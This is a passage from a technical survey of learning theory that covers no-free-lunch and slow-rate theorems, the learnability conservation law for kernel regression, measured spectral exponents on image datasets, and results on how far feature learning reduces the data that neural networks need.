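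In this result the bad target may change with n, so it leaves open whether each fixed target is learned at a reasonable rate. The slow-rate theorem shows that no single rate holds for all fixed targets. Devroye proved it for classification in 1982, and Györfi, Kohler, Krzyżak and Walk give a regression version in *A Distribution-Free Theory of Nonparametric Regression* (2002). For every learner and every sequence of positive numbers a_1, a_2, … that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a fixed target on which the learner's expected excess risk exceeds a_n for infinitely many n. This target takes only the values 1 and −1 and is observed without noise at uniform inputs on [0, 1].

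The idea is to use infinitely many cells, with probabilities p_1, p_2, …, and to choose the sign on each by a coin toss. A sample of size n misses cell j with probability (1 − p_j)^n, and the learner can then do no better there than predict zero. Averaged over the coin tosses, the excess risk is at least

Σ_j p_j·(1 − p_j)^n.

If p_j falls like 1/(j·log² j), this sum shrinks only like 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the number of examples. Other choices of p_j make it shrink even more slowly. The full proof then shows that one fixed set of signs is bad for infinitely many n.

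### A conservation law for kernel regression

These three theorems hold for every learner. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) proved a sharper result for kernels in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. For a target f of length 1 and noiseless labels, they define the learnability of f as the average over inputs of f(x)·f̂(x), where f̂ is the trained predictor. The learnability of a kernel eigenfunction lies between 0, when f̂ contains none of it, and 1, when f̂ contains all of it.

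The conservation law applies to any complete set of orthogonal targets of length 1. If kernel ridge regression learns each target in turn from the same n inputs, the learnabilities add up to exactly n without a penalty and to less than n with one. The law holds exactly for every training set whose kernel matrix K is invertible.

The proof is a short calculation. Without a penalty, the predictor is

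f̂(x) = Σ_ij κ(x, x_i)·(K⁻¹)_ij·f(x_j).

Let the target be the eigenfunction φ_l. Averaging φ_l(x)·κ(x, x_i) over x gives λ_l φ_l(x_i), so the learnability of φ_l is

Σ_ij λ_l φ_l(x_i) φ_l(x_j)·(K⁻¹)_ij.

Summing λ_l φ_l(x_i) φ_l(x_j) over l gives K_ij, so the total is the trace of K·K⁻¹, which is n. A trace is the same in every basis, so the total is too.

Stopping gradient flow early also lowers the total learnability. At time t, an eigenvalue k_j of K contributes 1 − exp(−2k_j t/n) instead of 1. Each contribution is at most 2k_j t/n, and the eigenvalues of the two-layer ReLU kernel add up to n/2, so the total is at most the smaller of t and n.

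Four equally spaced points on a circle are enough to illustrate the law. On these points, the ReLU kernel with biases from earlier equals 1 for identical inputs, 1/3 for inputs 90 degrees apart and 0 for opposite inputs. Its eigenfunctions are a constant, a cosine, a sine and the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1. The table gives the learnability of each eigenfunction from two examples.

| Target | Eigenvalue | Inputs at 0° and 90° | Inputs at 0° and 180° | Average over all pairs | Approximate formula |
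|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5/12 | 0.625 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 0.656 |
| Cosine | 1/4 | 0.563 | 1 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| Sine | 1/4 | 0.563 | 0 | 0.542 | 0.534 |
| Alternating | 1/12 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.276 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The kernel can change how the total is divided among the patterns but cannot raise it above 2. Simon and colleagues prove that raising one eigenvalue never improves the learning of any other eigenfunction. The last column uses the recovered fractions p_l from the formula for the cost of overfitting, where the condition N(μ) = n is the conservation law. Although the formula assumes Gaussian coordinates, it comes within 0.06 of the true averages even with four points.

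When a pattern has low learnability, training on a little data can give a larger error than using no data. Trained on the alternating pattern at 0° and 90°, the regression predicts −0.5 and 0.5 at the other two points, where the target is 1 and −1. Its mean squared error is 1.125, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere. Simon and colleagues show more generally that, without a penalty, the first few examples increase the error on any eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is below Σλ_j²/(2Σλ_j). Quadratic targets in 100 dimensions meet this condition for the two-layer ReLU kernel without biases, and the risk formula gives an excess risk of about 1.16 after interpolating 100 noiseless examples.

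### How well the formulas predict trained networks

Simon and colleagues first checked the conservation law on a circle of ten points, using each of the ten eigenfunctions as the target in turn. The learnabilities added up to exactly n for kernel regression and approximately n for wide trained networks of varying depth and activation function.

They then compared the predicted learnability and test error with those of trained networks that had four hidden layers of 500 ReLU neurons. The targets were eigenfunctions on a circle, a hypercube and a sphere, and two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In every case the predicted curves agreed well with the measured averages, taken over 30 runs for the synthetic targets and 15 for the images. On the eight-dimensional hypercube the predictions remained informative down to a width of 50, far narrower than the theorems in earlier sections require.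 Higher learning rates tended to make the match worse.

This is strong evidence that the formulas describe moderately wide networks on small tasks. But they require the eigenvalues and the target's components as inputs, which Simon and colleagues estimated from about 10,000 labelled images for the image problems. The formulas are therefore more useful for explaining a learning curve than for forecasting one on an unfamiliar task.

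### One sample size for each target, or one for all

Whether the theorem of Park and colleagues conflicts with these results depends on the order of two phrases. Compare:

- For every target there is a sample size n that is large enough.
- There is a sample size n that is large enough for every target.

The second statement is false, since for any n and any learner we can build a bad target out of 2n cells. The first statement is compatible with all four theorems. Wolpert's average covers only inputs outside the sample, and on a finite domain a large enough sample includes every input. The target built from 2n cells becomes learnable if the cells stay fixed while n grows. The slow-rate theorem allows the excess risk to reach zero eventually, and the conservation law allows each pattern's learnability to approach 1 as n increases. Stone proved in 1977 that some methods satisfy the first statement,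 including one that averages the labels of the k nearest training inputs, where k grows more slowly than n.

Park and colleagues make a statement of the first kind, because their n depends on λ_ε, which depends on the target. A user who does not know the target therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether a sample is large enough.

All of this uncertainty comes from the approximation error. For the linearised network, the contraction argument bounds the estimation error by T/√(2dn) for every target and every noise distribution, provided the labels lie between −1 and 1. A user who picks T can therefore choose n in advance so that the estimation error is small whatever the target is. The user still doesn't know whether a network trained on unlimited data for time T would be close to that target. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in general terms, saying that theory can rule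 out overfitting or underfitting in advance, but apparently not both.

We cannot settle the question from the data either. Suppose every label is a fair coin toss between 1 and −1. The target is then zero everywhere, and a network that outputs zero has no excess risk. Now suppose the sphere is divided into ten billion equal cells, the target on each cell is set to 1 or −1 in advance by a coin toss, and the labels have no noise. Among 10,000 random inputs, the probability that at least two share a cell is at most 0.5%, so the labels in the sample again look like independent coin tosses. But a network that outputs zero now has an excess risk of 1. No test on 10,000 examples can reliably distinguish the two cases, although λ_ε is 1/(4d) in the first and tiny in the second.

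Held-out data can still measure the total risk. If predictions are clipped to lie between −1 and 1, each squared error is between 0 and 4. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 12,000 fresh examples are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the target. This does not contradict any no-free-lunch theorem, because the estimate only measures the risk after training. In the coin-toss example, the estimate would correctly be about 1 in both cases, but it would not show whether the cause is noise or an unlearned target.

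### Does no free lunch explain the required n and m?

If λ_ε is much smaller than 1/d, both m and n must grow much faster with d, which Park and colleagues say is "to be expected from the no-free-lunch principle". Later they argue that m and T_ε may have to be arbitrarily large because they make no assumptions about f*.

Their first premise is that the theorem covers every bounded target. This must be restricted to targets the network can represent, but these still include the targets built from symmetric cells, so the no-free-lunch theorems still apply. Their next premise, that no single n can work for all these targets, is correct, and it follows that n must grow without limit over a sequence of increasingly hard targets.

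None of this determines how large n must be for targets with a given λ_ε. For quadratic targets in 100 dimensions, no free lunch implies that kernel regression needs about 5,000 examples to learn them all well, roughly one for each of the 5,049 independent patterns, as shown earlier. Without noise, 5,049 examples in general position are also enough, because ordinary least squares on the quadratic patterns then recovers any such target exactly. Noise raises the number by an amount that depends on its variance and the desired accuracy. The published condition, which requires more than 10^3,200 examples, therefore comes from the method of proof.

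No-free-lunch theorems give no lower bound on the data needed to learn one particular quadratic target, because a learner that always outputs that target needs no data. Such bounds only make sense for a class of targets among which the learner has to choose.

The argument about width and training time is weaker still. No-free-lunch theorems limit what anyone can infer from n examples, even with unlimited computing power, but the approximation theorem is about training on unlimited data, where this limit disappears. No fixed width works for every target because a finite network can represent only a limited range of functions. The minimum width from the earlier counting argument reflects this, and it is far below what the published drift condition requires. Similarly, T_ε has no upper limit because gradient flow learns patterns with small eigenvalues slowly, a delay that solving the same regression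 problem directly would avoid.

Park and colleagues may have meant the no-free-lunch principle loosely, as a reminder that a guarantee without assumptions cannot have a uniform rate. If so, they are right, but the principle does not support the size of their conditions.

### Are real tasks like the average task?

Many researchers reply to no-free-lunch theorems that real tasks are nothing like a random draw from all possible targets, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a data set is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all randomly labelled data sets have close to the maximum complexity, so no program much shorter than the list of labels can reproduce those labels.

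They turn this into a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Draw n labels at random from C classes. With high probability, every classifier that a program of K bits can describe has a cross-entropy on those data, a standard measure of classification loss, of at least about

ln C − (K/n)·ln 2.

For a million random labels in two classes, a classifier of 100,000 bits can reach a cross-entropy of about 0.62 at best, while random guessing gives 0.69. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and several tabular datasets far below their uncompressed size, which shows with extremely high confidence that these labels are not uniformly random. They also rearranged tabular data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Compression-based bounds still guaranteed useful accuracy,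 so the networks' bias towards simple patterns is not specific to image data.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the uniform average on different grounds. Weighting all labellings equally assumes that past examples carry no information about new ones, so the theorem shows only that all learners are equal in a world where learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that those who prefer another weighting must justify it, and that averaging over all possible weightings makes all learners equal again. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this second average needs justifying as much as the first. In Wolpert's later restatement, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a learner's performance depends on an inner product between two vectors that each have one entry for every possible target. This version emphasises how well a learner matches the world more than the equality of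 all learners.

Ebtekar and colleagues raise a harder problem for the appeal to real tasks. Even if a learner has seen the complete solutions to many earlier tasks, the counting proof applies again, with each whole task treated as a single example. Among all sequences of tasks that agree with the past, every possible next task occurs equally often. The learner therefore cannot prove from its experience with structured tasks that the next one will be structured. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring predictors that short programs can produce from the information already available. An ideal learner of this kind does worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other's code already contains extra information about the data, but no computer can run this learner exactly.

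The counting argument shows that logic alone cannot prove the next task will be structured, but it gives no reason to expect a random one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest a more practical approach, treating a learning algorithm as taking two inputs, the data and a model that represents the user's assumptions. Theory can then guarantee good performance relative to the model. The results on kernel regression fit this description well, since the user specifies the expected targets through the kernel and the source condition.

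The dispute about averages affects only Wolpert's theorem, because the other three assume no distribution over targets. Simon and colleagues regard their law as more informative because it sums over a single basis instead of all conceivable targets.

Even if real tasks are simple in the sense of Goldblum and colleagues, they may not be simple for a given kernel, because a short description does not guarantee a large λ_ε. The function sign(x_1x_2x_3) can be written in one line of code, but the network without biases cannot learn any of it. A linear function with 100 random coefficients, each given to many decimal places, needs a long program but has the largest eigenvalue in the spectrum. Whether a kernel suits real tasks depends on how their targets are spread over its eigenfunctions. For their MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, Simon and colleagues found that the tasks with higher learnability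 had more weight on the leading eigenfunctions. That supports the use of kernels on those tasks, but four two-class problems are weak evidence about tasks in general.

### When a generalisation bound can be tight

No-free-lunch theorems also limit how accurate a bound can be. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether any bound can be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every combination of learning algorithm and data distribution. They call a setting overparameterised if no algorithm can learn all the distributions under consideration from n examples.

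Some bounds are computed only from the training sample and the trained predictor. Let v be the VC dimension of the class of predictors, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the number of training examples n is at most v/2, any estimate of the true error computed this way is off by about 1/8 or more for a large share of algorithms and distributions.

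The reason is that very different algorithms can output the same predictor. Suppose a predictor h fits all n examples. If it came from an algorithm that always outputs h when h fits, and h happens to be the true labelling, its error is 0. If it came from an algorithm that picks at random among all predictors that fit, it is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. With v equally likely inputs and n = v/2, at least half the inputs are unseen, so the error is at least about 1/4. The estimate uses only h and the sample, so it is the same in both cases and must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them.

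Nagarajan and Kolter had shown limits of this kind for uniform convergence bounds in particular examples, but this result covers any formula based on the sample and the predictor. It applies to classification. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds it covers.

A bound may be tighter if it also takes into account a full description of the algorithm. For this case, Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off: an algorithm that learns certain parts of a rich class well cannot have a tight bound over the whole class. One example uses linear functions with 11 possible labels and algorithms biased towards some of these functions. The true error of such an algorithm is either 0 or 10/11, depending on whether it found the right function. No estimate comes within 0.45 of the true error with probability above 0.6, while choosing between the two values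 at random succeeds with probability 0.5.

Their follow-up, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), shows that an algorithm has tight bounds if its loss is sufficiently stable, but not if its preferences make it unstable. These results hold on average over a fixed family of distributions, so they do not require the bound to be tight for every distribution.

Early-stopped gradient flow has at least one form of stability. In the linearised network, by the same contraction argument as before, changing one label by at most 2 changes the length of the weight vector by at most 2√2·T/n at time T, so no prediction changes by more than 2T/n. For a linear target in 100 dimensions with ε = 0.1, where T_ε is about 2,400, this bound is 0.5 with 9,600 examples and 0.0004 with 11 million. A network trained to interpolation lacks this stability, since changing a label changes its prediction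 at that input by the same amount.

The theorem of Park and colleagues applies to one algorithm and depends on the target through λ_ε, so the 2023 impossibility results do not apply to it. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every bound for overparameterised models state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for. Park and colleagues state their theorem for all bounded targets, and the restriction on targets enters only through λ_ε. An equivalent but clearer statement would fix an eigenvalue λ in advance and guarantee a small excess risk for every target whose spectral tail beyond λ is below ε/4. One sample size would then work for the whole class, and users could see what they have to assume.

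## Whether the cost belongs to the task or to the kernel

A guarantee for targets with a small spectral tail beyond λ is useful only if real targets have small tails, and measurements on image data show that many do not. But the tail depends on the kernel as well as the task, and a network outside the kernel regime changes its kernel as it learns. A task with a heavy tail under one kernel may therefore need a lot of data with that kernel but not with every method.

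### Real targets have heavy tails

Suppose again that the eigenvalues fall like l^(−b) and the target's squared components like l^(−1−a), so the squared tail beyond pattern L is of order L^(−a). With noisy labels, the best excess risk falls like n^(−a/(a+1)). If the labels have almost no noise, kernel regression can fit roughly n patterns from n examples, and the excess risk falls like n^(−a).

*Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (2019) estimated a by projecting the labels onto the eigenvectors of a kernel matrix. It found a = 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, both very close to the slopes of the measured learning curves. At those slopes, halving the squared error takes about 7 times as much data for MNIST and 20,000 times as much for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is therefore harder than the seemingly contrived target in an earlier example, which had squared components l^(−1.2) and a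 = 0.2, and needed more than 10¹³ patterns.

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) measured both exponents for ResNet image classifiers. They computed each kernel from the gradients of an actual network, either at random initialisation or after pretraining on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The table gives their figures, converted to the notation used here.

| Data set and kernel | b | a, the predicted slope | Measured slope | Factor of data that halves the error |
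|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained | 1.66 | 0.195 | 0.166 | 65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained | 1.35 | 0.204 | 0.188 | 40 |
| CIFAR-10, untrained | 1.54 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 130,000 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 1.27 | 0.181 | 0.162 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100, untrained | 1.48 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 3×10²¹ |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 1.26 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 270 |
| Food-101, pretrained | 1.20 | 0.087 | 0.099 | 1,100 |

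For Food-101, the paper gives the measured slope as 0.985 in one place and 0.099 in another, and only 0.099 is compatible with the prediction. The last column extrapolates the power laws far beyond the size of any real data set, so the figure for the untrained CIFAR-100 kernel shows only that the learning curve is almost flat.

In every row a is smaller than b, so the squared kernel norm Σ c_l²/λ_l is infinite if the power laws continue. Wei and colleagues saw direct signs of this on Fashion-MNIST, where the norm of the interpolating predictor grew faster than √n while its error on new data fell. A bound proportional to the norm divided by √n therefore increases as the true error falls. On each of five data sets, the norm divided by √n correlated negatively with the true error, with correlations from −0.48 to −0.79. Park and colleagues thus had good reason to drop the usual assumption of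 a finite kernel norm.

Heavy tails also slow training. At the rate t^(−a/b) found earlier for unlimited data, halving the excess risk on CIFAR-10 would require multiplying the training time by about ten million with the untrained kernel and by 130 with the pretrained one.

### How far to trust the measured exponents

A finite kernel matrix reproduces only the largest eigenvalues accurately, and the largest ones often do not follow the power law of the rest. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (2023) showed this problem on 2,000 synthetic examples whose true exponents were 1.1 for the eigenvalues and 1.3 for the squared components. Fitting lines directly to the measured spectrum gave 0.90 and 1.37, while an indirect method gave 1.13 and 1.30. The indirect method estimates the eigenvalue exponent from how the trace of the inverse kernel matrix changes as n grows, and the other exponent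 from the slope of the learning curve.

However, an exponent read off the learning curve will automatically agree with that curve's slope. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) estimates the difficulty of two-class versions of CIFAR-10 and MNIST in the same way. A better test is to use the exponents to predict something else. *More is Better* predicts how the test error changes with the ridge penalty, and with one fitted scale factor per curve, the predictions closely matched experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (pictures of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The fits needed no label noise, and the best penalty was close to zero, so interpolation was nearly optimal on these tasks until the experimenters added noise.

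Wei and colleagues avoided the circularity by estimating both exponents from the training inputs and labels alone, and their predicted slopes are within 0.03 of the measured ones. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021) also fitted the exponents to the data rather than the learning curves, then added Gaussian noise to the labels. For odd versus even digits in MNIST, the learning curve moved from the noiseless to the noisy rate as the noise increased. For T-shirts versus coats in Fashion-MNIST, only the noiseless rate appeared at the noise levels and sample sizes tried. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) also found very good overall agreement between predictions and measurements for classification error, on sets of 10,000 to 14,702 images.

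These experiments support the power-law description for kernel regression on standard image sets, but they don't justify inferring a kernel from the slope of a trained network's learning curve. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) tracked the tangent kernels of trained networks and found that increasing model size and data set size improves performance with similar exponents but has opposite effects on the kernel. Larger models, for instance, had kernels of lower effective rank.

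### Alignment between kernel and target

Alignment is how much of the target lies on patterns with large eigenvalues. In the table, pretraining made the eigenvalues fall more slowly, which raises the effective dimension, yet it improved every learning curve because it increased alignment. The eigenvalues alone therefore cannot explain why pretrained networks learn new tasks from less data.

Liu, Fokoue and colleagues (2026), in *On Kernel Eigen-Alignments of KRR*, measure alignment by the inner product of the label vector with each eigenvector of the kernel matrix. When they built artificial labels from one eigenvector at a time, the test error rose steadily from the leading eigenvectors to the trailing ones. Their finite-sample bound makes no assumption about the input distribution, but it depends on an unobserved ideal kernel matrix and divides by the gaps between that matrix's eigenvalues.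 Those gaps are tiny for kernels on the sphere, where thousands of eigenfunctions share one eigenvalue.

They also argue that the training error has little value for predicting the test error, because any kernel matrix of full rank can fit any labels. Wei and colleagues nevertheless predicted the test error accurately with generalised cross-validation, a classical formula that starts from the training error:

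(training error) / [(1/n)·Σ_j λ/(λ + k_j/n)]²,

where k_j are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and λ is the ridge penalty. More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. The two results are compatible. As the penalty goes to zero, so do the training error and the factor that divides it, and only their ratio is informative.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, do without the kernel matrix altogether. Let γ_i be the variance of the inputs along their i-th principal direction. For rotation-invariant kernels, they propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data, in the principal coordinates. The eigenvalue of a degree-k product is then approximately

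c_k · (product of the k variances involved),

where c_k depends only on the kernel, the degree and the typical length of the inputs. They proved this for Gaussian inputs in two limits, one for very wide Gaussian kernels and one for kernels whose c_k fall very fast.

The formula shows that the d^k requirement depends on the input distribution. If 100 directions share a total variance of 1 equally, each has variance 0.01, and a product of two distinct coordinates has an eigenvalue of c_2·10⁻⁴. If ten of the directions instead hold half the variance, or 0.05 each, a quadratic product within those ten has an eigenvalue 25 times larger than before, and a cubic one 125 times larger. Patterns in the other 90 directions become harder to learn. Some high-degree targets therefore need much less data when they depend on a few strong directions.

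Karkada and colleagues predicted learning curves on CIFAR-5m (a much larger synthetic version of CIFAR-10), SVHN and ImageNet. For artificial polynomial targets, they needed only the covariance of the images and the formula for the kernel. For real labels, they also had to estimate the target's components. Because images are not exactly Gaussian, the polynomials overlap slightly and a plain projection would count some variation twice, so they made the polynomials orthogonal again before projecting. The approximation fails for narrow kernels and, with ReLU or Laplace kernels, for low-dimensional inputs. It also gets worse from CIFAR to SVHN, MNIST and tabular data, so the evidence outside complex images is weak. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) gives related support for predicting the spectrum from the inputs, by proving that a layer of random nonlinear features inherits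 the power-law exponent of the input covariance exactly.

### A target that depends on one direction

The target f*(x) = p(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector in d dimensions and p is a polynomial of degree k, has only d + k free parameters. A fixed rotation-invariant kernel still needs about d^k/k! examples to learn it, because the kernel captures the same share, on average, of every degree-k target.

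Most proofs about trained networks on such targets assume standard Gaussian inputs z. The kernel then needs about the same amount of data, because Gaussian vectors in high dimension have nearly equal lengths. The relevant patterns are the Hermite polynomials h_1(x) = x, h_2(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, h_3(x) = (x³ − 3x)/√6 and so on.

Suppose a network's output is still close to zero, and one of its hidden neurons has activation σ and a random unit weight vector w. For an example (z, y), gradient descent moves w in the direction y·σ'(w·z)·z, where σ' is the slope of σ. Suppose also that the label is y = h_q(u·z), and let ρ = u·w be the overlap between the neuron and the hidden direction u. At the start, ρ has size about 1/√d.

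To find the average movement along u, use the identity x·h_q(x) = √q·h_{q−1}(x) + √(q+1)·h_{q+1}(x). The average of h_i(u·z)·h_j(w·z) is ρ^j when i = j and zero otherwise. If s_j is the coefficient of h_j in σ', the average movement is therefore

√q·s_{q−1}·ρ^(q−1) + √(q+1)·s_{q+1}·ρ^(q+1).

For a linear target, q = 1 and the leading term is s_0, which is 1/2 for a ReLU in any dimension. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the averaged gradient has a component of 0.5 along u and a random error of length about 0.22, so its cosine with u is about 0.91. The neuron's initial weights had a cosine of about 0.03 with u. A large enough step makes the old weights negligible, and the neuron then responds mainly to u·z. In lazy training, the weights never move far enough for this to happen.

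For higher degrees the signal is much weaker, shrinking like d^(−(q−1)/2), while averaging over n examples still leaves a random error of length about √(d/n). The cosine between the step and u is about √n·d^(−q/2), which exceeds the 1/√d of a random vector only if n is above d^(q−1). Plain gradient descent on fresh examples therefore reduces the number of examples needed by only about a factor of d compared with the kernel. For a ReLU without a bias, s_2 and s_4 are zero, so a cubic target produces no signal.

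### Getting down to about d examples

Much of this cost disappears if training uses a nonlinear function of the label. The label y = h_3(u·z) is uncorrelated with u·z, but its cube is not:

E[y³·(u·z)] = E[x¹⁰ − 9x⁸ + 27x⁶ − 27x⁴]/6^(3/2) = 324/14.7 ≈ 22.

The average of y³·z therefore points towards u, and the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d. In practice a bounded function of the label works better, because y³ has huge outliers. Gradient descent can generate such functions by using the same batch twice. After the first step, w contains a multiple of y_i·z_i from each example i. The product w·z_i then depends on y_i, so the second gradient is a nonlinear function of the label.

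Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general theorem from this idea in *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* The generative exponent s* is the smallest degree s ≥ 1 at which some function of the label correlates with h_s(u·z). Up to logarithmic factors, their two-layer network recovers the direction u from about d^(s*/2) or d examples, whichever is larger. Since s* is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all others, about d examples are enough for a polynomial of any degree. They credit this polynomial case to Lee and co-workers and to Arnaboldi and co-workers. Once the neurons align with u, the network only has to fit a function of one variable, and the number of examples this takes does not grow with d.

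For a cubic in 100 dimensions, a kernel needs about 170,000 examples to reach an excess risk of 0.01. The trained network needs 100 examples multiplied by a constant and a power of a logarithm, but the theorem does not specify the constant or the exponent.

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a single hidden direction, and the algorithm is a modified gradient method that perturbs the weights. If only r coordinates of u are nonzero, with r well below √d, another version needs about r^(s*) examples. The norm-constrained networks of Huang and colleagues also cover targets that depend on several directions. The exponents in their bounds depend on the number of inputs to each component function, not on d. But their guarantee applies to the network that minimises the training error, and they do not prove that gradient descent finds it.

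The network's advantage over a kernel shrinks as the generative exponent s* grows. Chen and colleagues tested the function x²·exp(−x²), for which s* = 4, and the number of examples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted. The function's Hermite components at degrees 1, 2 and 3 are zero, so a kernel needs about d⁴/24 examples to learn anything beyond the constant, and the degree-4 part holds only about a sixth of the variance. In 100 dimensions, that is 4.4 million examples for the kernel, compared with a constant multiple of 10,000 for the network. The saving is large, but d² is still far more than the d examples that would suffice with unlimited computing time. No efficient statistical-query algorithm, which uses the data only through noisy averages, can do better than d^(s*/2).

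### A separation for every input distribution

Until October 2026, every proof that learned features have a computational advantage over fixed ones depended on a particular input distribution. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) removed this restriction and settled a question that Feldman and co-workers had posed earlier that year.

Each input consists of m blocks of m² bits. Each block has a hidden conjunction, which requires certain bits to be 1 and others to be 0, and the label is positive if at least one of the m conjunctions holds. A two-layer ReLU network takes one gradient step on its hidden weights, using only the signs of the gradient and adding noise to the biases, and then trains its output weights. After the first step, some neurons count how many conditions an input violates out of a set determined by the data. Combinations of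 these neurons approximate the conjunctions under any input distribution.

The running time is at most exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))), where ε is the permitted error rate. Any fixed list of features that represents every such target as the sign of a linear function must have at least 2^(cm) entries, for some constant c > 0. No kernel with fewer features can therefore represent all of these targets in this way, whether or not it is rotation-invariant.

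The comparison is slightly uneven, because the fixed features must represent every target exactly while the network may err on a fraction ε of inputs. The network's architecture also assumes that the blocks are known. The separation is asymptotic. With all constants set to 1 and ε fixed, m^(2/3)·log² m drops below m only when m exceeds about 25 million, which means more than 10²² input bits. The theorem proves the separation but does not estimate the benefit at practical sizes.

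### When no method can avoid the cost

For a general polynomial of degree k, with no hidden direction to find, learning new features cannot remove the d^k requirement. Each noiseless example supplies one linear equation for the target's D_k coefficients, so n examples leave at least D_k − n dimensions undetermined. If the coefficients are drawn from independent Gaussian distributions, scaled so that the target's average squared length is 1, every learner therefore has an average excess risk of at least 1 − n/D_k, which matches the lower bound for kernels. The data requirement here comes from the task, whereas for targets that depend on one direction it comes from the kernel.

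Two recent theorems about general polynomials fit this account, although both papers describe their methods as feature learning. Yang and Li's projection uses the eigenvectors of a fixed kernel matrix, and the kernel never adapts to the target. A separate procedure finds the degree when it is unknown. Their requirement of d^k/ε examples holds only for very small ε, so it amounts to at least d^(2k) examples, or about 10⁸ for a quadratic in 100 dimensions.

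Yang (2025), in *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning*, obtains d^k/ε for every ε below 1. A first gradient step selects which degrees the activation function should include, and the network then trains only its output weights. The first stage changes the kernel only by choosing among degrees, and the second is regression with a fixed rotation-invariant kernel. Selecting the right degrees avoids fitting noise along higher-degree patterns, but it cannot find a hidden direction.

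In other cases the obstacle is the training method or the architecture. A parity function indicates whether an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. Fixed features need exponentially many dimensions in d to represent all parities, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, learns them efficiently. According to Barzilai, researchers strongly believe that ordinary gradient training of standard networks cannot learn them efficiently. The architecture is the obstacle for the two-layer network without biases and the target sign(x_1x_2x_3), as shown earlier.

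### Partly trained networks and frozen kernels

It is also possible to train only some of a network's neurons and leave the others at random values. In *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, He, Lao and colleagues (2026) bound the approximation error as the proportion of trained neurons rises from 0 to 1. They report that training 4.1% of the neurons gives 90% of the improvement in the bound for a two-layer ReLU network with biases, in five dimensions, when the initial weights are badly matched to the target class.

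That figure follows from their formula. At a fixed width, the squared error bound is proportional to κ^1.75, where 1/κ = P + (1 − P)/67.9. The factor κ^1.75 falls from about 1,600 at P = 0, where κ = 67.9, to 1 at P = 1. Ninety per cent of that fall is complete when the factor reaches about 161, at κ = 18.3 and P = 4.1%. The bound is then still 161 times its value for a fully trainable network, so most of the proportional improvement comes at larger P.

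As far as data requirements are concerned, this theorem stays in the kernel regime, because its "trainable" neurons come from an ideal distribution suited to a fixed kernel's whole class of functions rather than from training on a particular target. It also gives no sample size. He and colleagues trained real networks of up to 15 layers and saw similar early gains in training error, but they did not measure how much data feature learning saves.

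The pretrained ResNets provide more direct evidence. Wei and colleagues froze the kernel after pretraining and used it for regression. The error rate was 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 19.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.3% and 15.9% when they trained the whole network further on each dataset. So a fixed kernel can retain most of the benefit of learned features if a network has first learned them from other data. Comparing these results with the untrained kernels in the earlier table is not a fair test of data efficiency, because the ResNets had already been trained on ImageNet.

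### The case for analysing kernels anyway

Supporters of kernel analysis can point to predictions that no theory of feature learning yet matches in detail. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) states that its formula predicts the error itself, where earlier work only bounded it, and holds for finite samples and without a ridge penalty. *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* argues that deep learning theory should study typical behaviour before worst cases, because average-case formulas get constant factors right. The gap between the 10⁴⁸ examples in Park and colleagues' condition and the roughly 10⁴ in the effective-dimension estimate supports that view.

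Kernel eigenvalues can also predict the behaviour of networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks outside the kernel regime on one polynomial at a time, with Gaussian inputs and with CIFAR-5m images. The training time needed to reach a squared error of 0.1 was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the predicted kernel eigenvalue. In the kernel regime it would be proportional to 1/λ. Polynomials with smaller eigenvalues still took longer to learn, as the kernel predicts, but one with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long instead of 100.

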